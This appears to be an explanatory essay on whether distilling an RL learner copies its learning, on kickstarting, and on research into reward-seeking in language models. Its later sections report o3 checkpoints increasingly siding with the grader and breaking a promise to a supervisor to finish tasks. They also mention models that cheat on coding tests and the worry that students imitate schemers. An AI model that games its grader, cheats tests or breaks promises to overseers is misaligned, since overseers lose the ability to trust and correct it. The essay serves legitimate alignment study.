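The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that imitating a learner's behaviour doesn't copy its learning. In his example, a language-model-style network is trained to predict the moves of a DQN that is learning Breakout, from the DQN's first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The network's weights are then frozen. If the DQN continued training, it would keep improving and might find strategies it had not used before. Byrnes expects the frozen network not to do this over the next ten million moves, even if all of them fit in its context.

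To keep up, the network would have to compute, from its temporary activations alone, what millions of weight updates would have done to the DQN. Each update depends on the previous one, so they must happen in order. A transformer, the usual language model design, passes information upward through a fixed number of layers for each token, perhaps a hundred. Later tokens can use what was computed for earlier ones, but only in the same layer or a higher one. A result from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only if the network outputs it as a token. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of learning steps in this way.

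His critics replied that written notes remove the limit. A reasoning model can write down a conclusion, which its lower layers can then use at once. Over a long context, the stored activations for those notes could partly replace the weight changes that occur in an ordinary learner. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model which kinds of notes help it most.

Byrnes thinks notes would help a model with fixed weights no more than a textbook would. He imagines a model trained on no linear algebra and then given textbooks on it, an experiment nobody has run. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, which requires other ideas, and he argues that the model would have to work through all of them again for each token it produces, however many notes it had. Critics answered that a good explanation can reduce the number of steps, and that much useful work needs few new concepts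 because the model learned most of them in pretraining.

By a rough calculation, written notes carry too little information for a student to simulate the DQN literally. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Writing out the Atari teacher's 1.7 million parameters once, at 32 bits each, would take more than three million tokens, and training changes the parameters many thousands of times. The calculation doesn't rule out every form of learning from notes, because a student wouldn't need to copy the weights. A note such as "a gap at the left edge lets the ball get behind the bricks" might contain most of what the teacher learned over a long stretch of training.

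Experiments have not settled the dispute. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents, a method called algorithm distillation, and reported that the transformers improved faster in context than the original agents had. Byrnes objects that a model can improve quickly because it already knows the solution from the histories, not because it has learned how to learn. He suggests ending the training histories before the teacher reaches its best play. If the student then found better strategies than any it had seen, it would have copied some of the teacher's ability to learn.

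Other critics object that the limit comes from transformers rather than from imitation itself. A network with a large internal state that it updates as it runs might imitate a learner for much longer. Developers can also periodically fine-tune a model on its own successful work, but Byrnes would attribute that learning to the program that updates the weights.

The argument matters when someone expects a student to inherit a teacher's persistence, meaning its capacity to find new ways to reach a goal after every known way has failed. If the teacher did that by changing its weights, the student will need further training of its own to do the same. The argument doesn't apply to most of the students considered so far, because their teachers' weights were frozen too. A student can in principle copy everything a finished Atari agent does.

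### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Game researchers often provide that training. In 2018, Schmitt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced kickstarting, in which a new agent learns from rewards and from a teacher at the same time. The loss is

L = L_RL + λ · average over the student's situations s of [ −Σₐ q(a | s) · log π(a | s) ].

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and the second is the distillation loss on situations that the student reaches itself. The weight λ falls during training, either on a fixed schedule or through an automatic search. Early on, the teacher supplies a target for every move, so the student doesn't have to find its first rewards by random search. As λ falls, the rewards have more influence, and the student can depart from the teacher wherever another move earns a higher reward. On a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, a student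 with several specialist teachers matched the performance of an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final score was 42% higher.

Kickstarting could also correct a mistaken goal. A student that had copied a CoinRun teacher's habit of running right would start to lose reward once λ was low, if some training levels had the coin elsewhere.

Rewards for language models are often less reliable than game scores, so later training can make a student worse, as it did with the Qwen model that had picked up cheating from o4-mini. Greenblatt worries that the same could happen with scheming. If a student has learned to predict a capable schemer and a developer then rewards more capable behaviour, the easiest way for the student to improve may be to act more like the schemer.

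How quickly a trait returns depends on how common it is when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, and a simple case shows where one can come from. Let p be the probability that a response shows some trait, set by a single adjustable number θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let Δ be the extra reward that the trait earns. The average reward rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, so gradient ascent moves θ at that speed. Each change in θ then changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), which gives

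dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² · Δ.

A trait that starts at 10% needs about 13/Δ units of training time to reach 50%, and one that starts at 1% needs about 108/Δ. Distillation that made the trait ten times rarer would make it take about eight times as long to return, but wouldn't prevent its return. DeepSeek's method of dividing by the group's standard deviation would shorten the delay, because it gives more weight to rare successes. In this model, the trait would never return only if its probability were exactly zero, which doesn't happen in a real student.

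Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiment gives a reason to expect a longer delay when the student starts from random weights. Distilling into the original base model removes the changes reinforcement learning made to the weights but keeps everything from pretraining.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may add a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. In a boat-racing game, an agent drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This was reward hacking, but it couldn't have been reward-seeking in Meinke's sense because the agent had no concept of a grader. A language model can reason about graders and training because its training data describes them. Reward-seeking therefore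 has no counterpart in an Atari agent, and it is hard to detect because a model with this goal behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and papers which stated that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them. If R is how often a copy writes in style f, the measure is

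gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't),

where logit R = log[R/(1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set two parties against each other because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it.

They applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) grew during the run. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

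In another version of the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether honesty or finishing the task matters more.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
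|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A single run can't show that reinforcement learning generally has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not encourage reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

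*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) studies why such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. If 100,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind gets practice in 1,000 of them, while asking what the grader will check can help in all 100,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts very rare. Variety helped game students by ruling out unintended strategies, but it can't rule out one that earns full reward in every environment.

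All this concerns how reward-seeking grows in a model undergoing reinforcement learning. Whether a student would acquire it from that model's traces is a separate question. In their main experiments on o3, Højmark and colleagues tested the checkpoints, not students distilled from them. However, they checked their method on models that were, in effect, distilled. They instructed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the grader, kept the trajectories in which it did so, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared to be the model's own aim. Then they fine-tuned the same model on the rewritten trajectories, without the instruction.

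Two copies of the student learned from the same trajectories, then read documents that differed on whether it was the grader or users who preferred a certain feature of Python code. The rates at which the two copies used the feature differed by 81 percentage points. The difference was 29 points for the original model and 83 for a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained it by reinforcement learning. By this measure, imitation produced about as much grader-seeking as reinforcement learning did. A fixed habit can't explain the student's result, because its two copies differed only in the documents they read.

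The aim was explicit in these traces, whereas it might be only occasionally explicit in a real teacher's. Imitation also worked less well when it went against the model's existing leanings. A student trained the same way to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of the four kinds of task, although less than the original model had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such fine-tuning teaches surface patterns more than deep preferences. Their test can't show whether this is true, because a student that only predicts what a grader-pleasing assistant would write should respond to the documents the same way as one that acts to please the grader.
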